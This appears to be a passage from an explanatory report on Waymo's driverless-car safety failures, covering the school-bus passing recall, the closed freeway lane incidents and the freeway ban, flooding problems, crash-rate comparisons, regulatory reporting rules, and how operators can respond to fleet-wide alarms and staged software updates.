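Waymo's monitoring of its cars on the road detected the earliest known case on September 22. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the number of cars passing school buses and found the cause. On October 30 a safety committee decided to issue an urgent update, which reached the cars between November 5 and 17. The last car was updated eight weeks after the earliest known case. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations related to the flaw, dated from September 25 to November 14, and no collisions.

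People outside the company noticed too. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 because of media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district complained that five of them happened after Waymo had assured it, in a letter dated November 5, that software updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since Waymo was installing it until November 17.

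A later case had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff a question about whether the bus had active signals. A worker in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This is the preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A monitor that checked only the car's software would have missed this failure, because the software had stopped the car and sent remote staff the right question.

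In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo finished installing it. The update did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them. If there had been 20 violations in the two months before the update and 30 in the ten months after, most would have come afterwards even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%.

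NHTSA keeps the total number confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the real rates. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Citations are an incomplete measure because a car can pass a bus without anyone reporting it.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's problems on freeways came back after a recall. This timeline comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also submitted by Waymo, and later news reports.

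| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones |
| From April 20 | A Waymo safety committee reviews the incidents and restricts freeway driving until the company has improved its response to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 19 | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
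| June 8 | Waymo decides on a recall |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs new software, and cars begin to return to freeways on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| November 9 | Another three |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| November 17 | The ban becomes public, and Waymo confirms that it has stopped freeway rides in all its markets |

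Waymo's committee acted within a day in May, but in the autumn freeway rides continued for more than five weeks after the first new incident. On November 5, three cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On November 6, a car on Highway 280 tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic while workers removed crash debris, and a video of this spread widely. Inquisitr quotes the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which found that the cars had entered construction zones despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

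The June update had therefore failed within 14 weeks of the return to freeways. Waymo filed another recall on November 19. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of cars affected at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on a remedy. Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

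Waymo says that none of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision or injury. So few incidents provide only weak evidence that the risk is low. If each one independently had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 11.

At half a million rides a week, the fleet had about one closed-lane incident per 260,000 rides over this period. Most rides never come near a closed freeway lane, so this low rate doesn't show how well the cars handle closures. To measure that, the monitor should divide the number of incidents by the number of closures the cars encountered.

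The school-bus flaw and some of the earlier freeway incidents came from software that ranked two sensible goals in the wrong order. At the bus, the software prioritised clearing the road over waiting, and on the freeway it prioritised avoiding other hazards over staying out of a construction zone. A separate check on each forbidden action could have overridden these choices, but only if the car recognised the situation, and some cars did not recognise the construction zone.

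NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another Waymo problem, in which cars on faster roads could slow down for a flooded lane but fail to stop. By April 20, 2026, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure, according to NHTSA. About two weeks after the May recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars entering flooded areas, SFist (2026) reported.

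### Fewer crashes and repeated failures

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. When Waymo announced its school-bus recall, its chief safety officer said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

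Waymo researchers described the method in a 2025 paper on the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles. They counted the crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA, whoever was at fault, and used police records and traffic data to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. They adjusted this estimate for where Waymo drives within each city and for injury crashes that people never report to the police.

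The estimate depends on these adjustments, and it is difficult to account for every difference in weather, time of day and type of trip. But the gap is large enough that if human drivers had only half as many injury crashes as Waymo estimated, Waymo's cars would still have had 64% fewer than the human drivers. The overall comparison provides little evidence about safety on freeways, because the 2025 paper did not cover them and Waymo's public freeway rides had operated for only about half a year before the May suspension.

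The figures are also much weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average 2.7 over 270 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have a 7% chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

A good average can hide a specific failure because the failure adds little to the total. Suppose human drivers would have had four injury crashes per million miles, or 1,080 over 270 million miles. A fleet with 82% fewer would have about 194. If a new flaw caused ten more, the fleet would still have 81% fewer than the human drivers. A flaw that has not yet caused a crash, like the one involving school buses, does not affect the comparison.

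The average and the list of violations also test different intentions. An operator can use the average to check whether its fleet causes fewer injuries than human drivers. But if it also intends its cars never to pass a stopped school bus, any violation is a departure from that intention, however good the average is. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall. That comparison can help judge how urgent the problem is, but it does not make the violation acceptable.

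### What regulators require

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gives them five days to report serious crashes and lets them report less serious ones monthly. For example, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on January 28. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries.

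The order covers crashes, so it does not require a company to report that a car passed a school bus or entered a closed lane without hitting anything. This is a serious gap for a regulator that wants to detect flaws before they injure someone. Recall law applies to defects even if they have not caused a crash, but the company usually has to identify the defect first.

California can also restrict a company's permit, as it did in November. To return to the state's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. New state regulations also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report more data, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

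European rules put more weight on monitoring after approval. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping in cars with a driver, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-related incidents, correct gaps they find and report critical incidents to the approval authority. The UN's vehicle forum has since drawn up a broader regulation for automated driving systems. EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to monitor them in service and report safety-critical events and overall performance.

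Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles and publish its conclusions. The vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to start the full system in the second half of 2027, so in 2026 companies can run only trials and pilot services.

None of these rules requires a particular statistical test. A regulator could run its own test if it received every violation and the number of relevant encounters. With only a count of crashes, it would discover most of the flaws described above too late.

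### What should the cars do after an alarm?

A trading program can stop sending orders instantly, but a driverless car that stops can still be an obstacle on the road. Suppose one stops in a freeway lane, and a driver approaching at 30 m/s first sees it from 60 metres away. If the driver reacts after one second and then brakes at 6 m/s², the approaching car travels 30 metres before braking and hits the stopped car at about 23 m/s (84 km/h).

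Moving can be dangerous too. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but the car had not correctly detected where she was.

The right response depends on where the car is and what the monitor has detected. If a car may have entered a construction zone, it should usually slow down and look for a safe way out. Waymo's June update made its cars reduce speed in this situation and let remote staff help more. A car with a failing sensor might finish a short journey on quiet streets but should avoid the freeway.

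An operator can respond to a fleet-wide alarm by suspending driving only in the dangerous situation. Waymo kept its cars on city streets when it suspended freeway rides. Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop driving around schools when children were arriving or leaving. Such limits cost less than shutting down the service, and an operator can impose them before engineers have found the cause.

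If the whole fleet has to stop, the operator should bring the cars in gradually, as Waymo did after the power cut, because thousands of cars stopping at once could block the streets. California's new rules let officials close an area to driverless cars during an emergency and require cars already inside to leave. Some may be unable to leave in gridlock, so the operator and the emergency services need to agree in advance on where stranded cars should wait.

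Operators can also limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few cars first. Suppose an update raises the rate of a dangerous mistake from one to ten per million miles, and engineers need a week after the alarm to fix it. If all 4,000 cars have the update, the alarm comes after about 14 hours and three or four mistakes, but the fleet makes about 40 more before the repair. If only 200 cars have it, the alarm comes after the same number of mistakes, which takes about 12 days, but the cars make only two more before the repair.

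Installing updates in stages also delays repairs. Waymo installed its school-bus update over 12 days, and at least one car received a citation nine days after the installation began. A trial on 200 cars may also miss problems that depend on the size of the fleet, such as a queue for remote help that forms only when thousands of cars need it at the same time.
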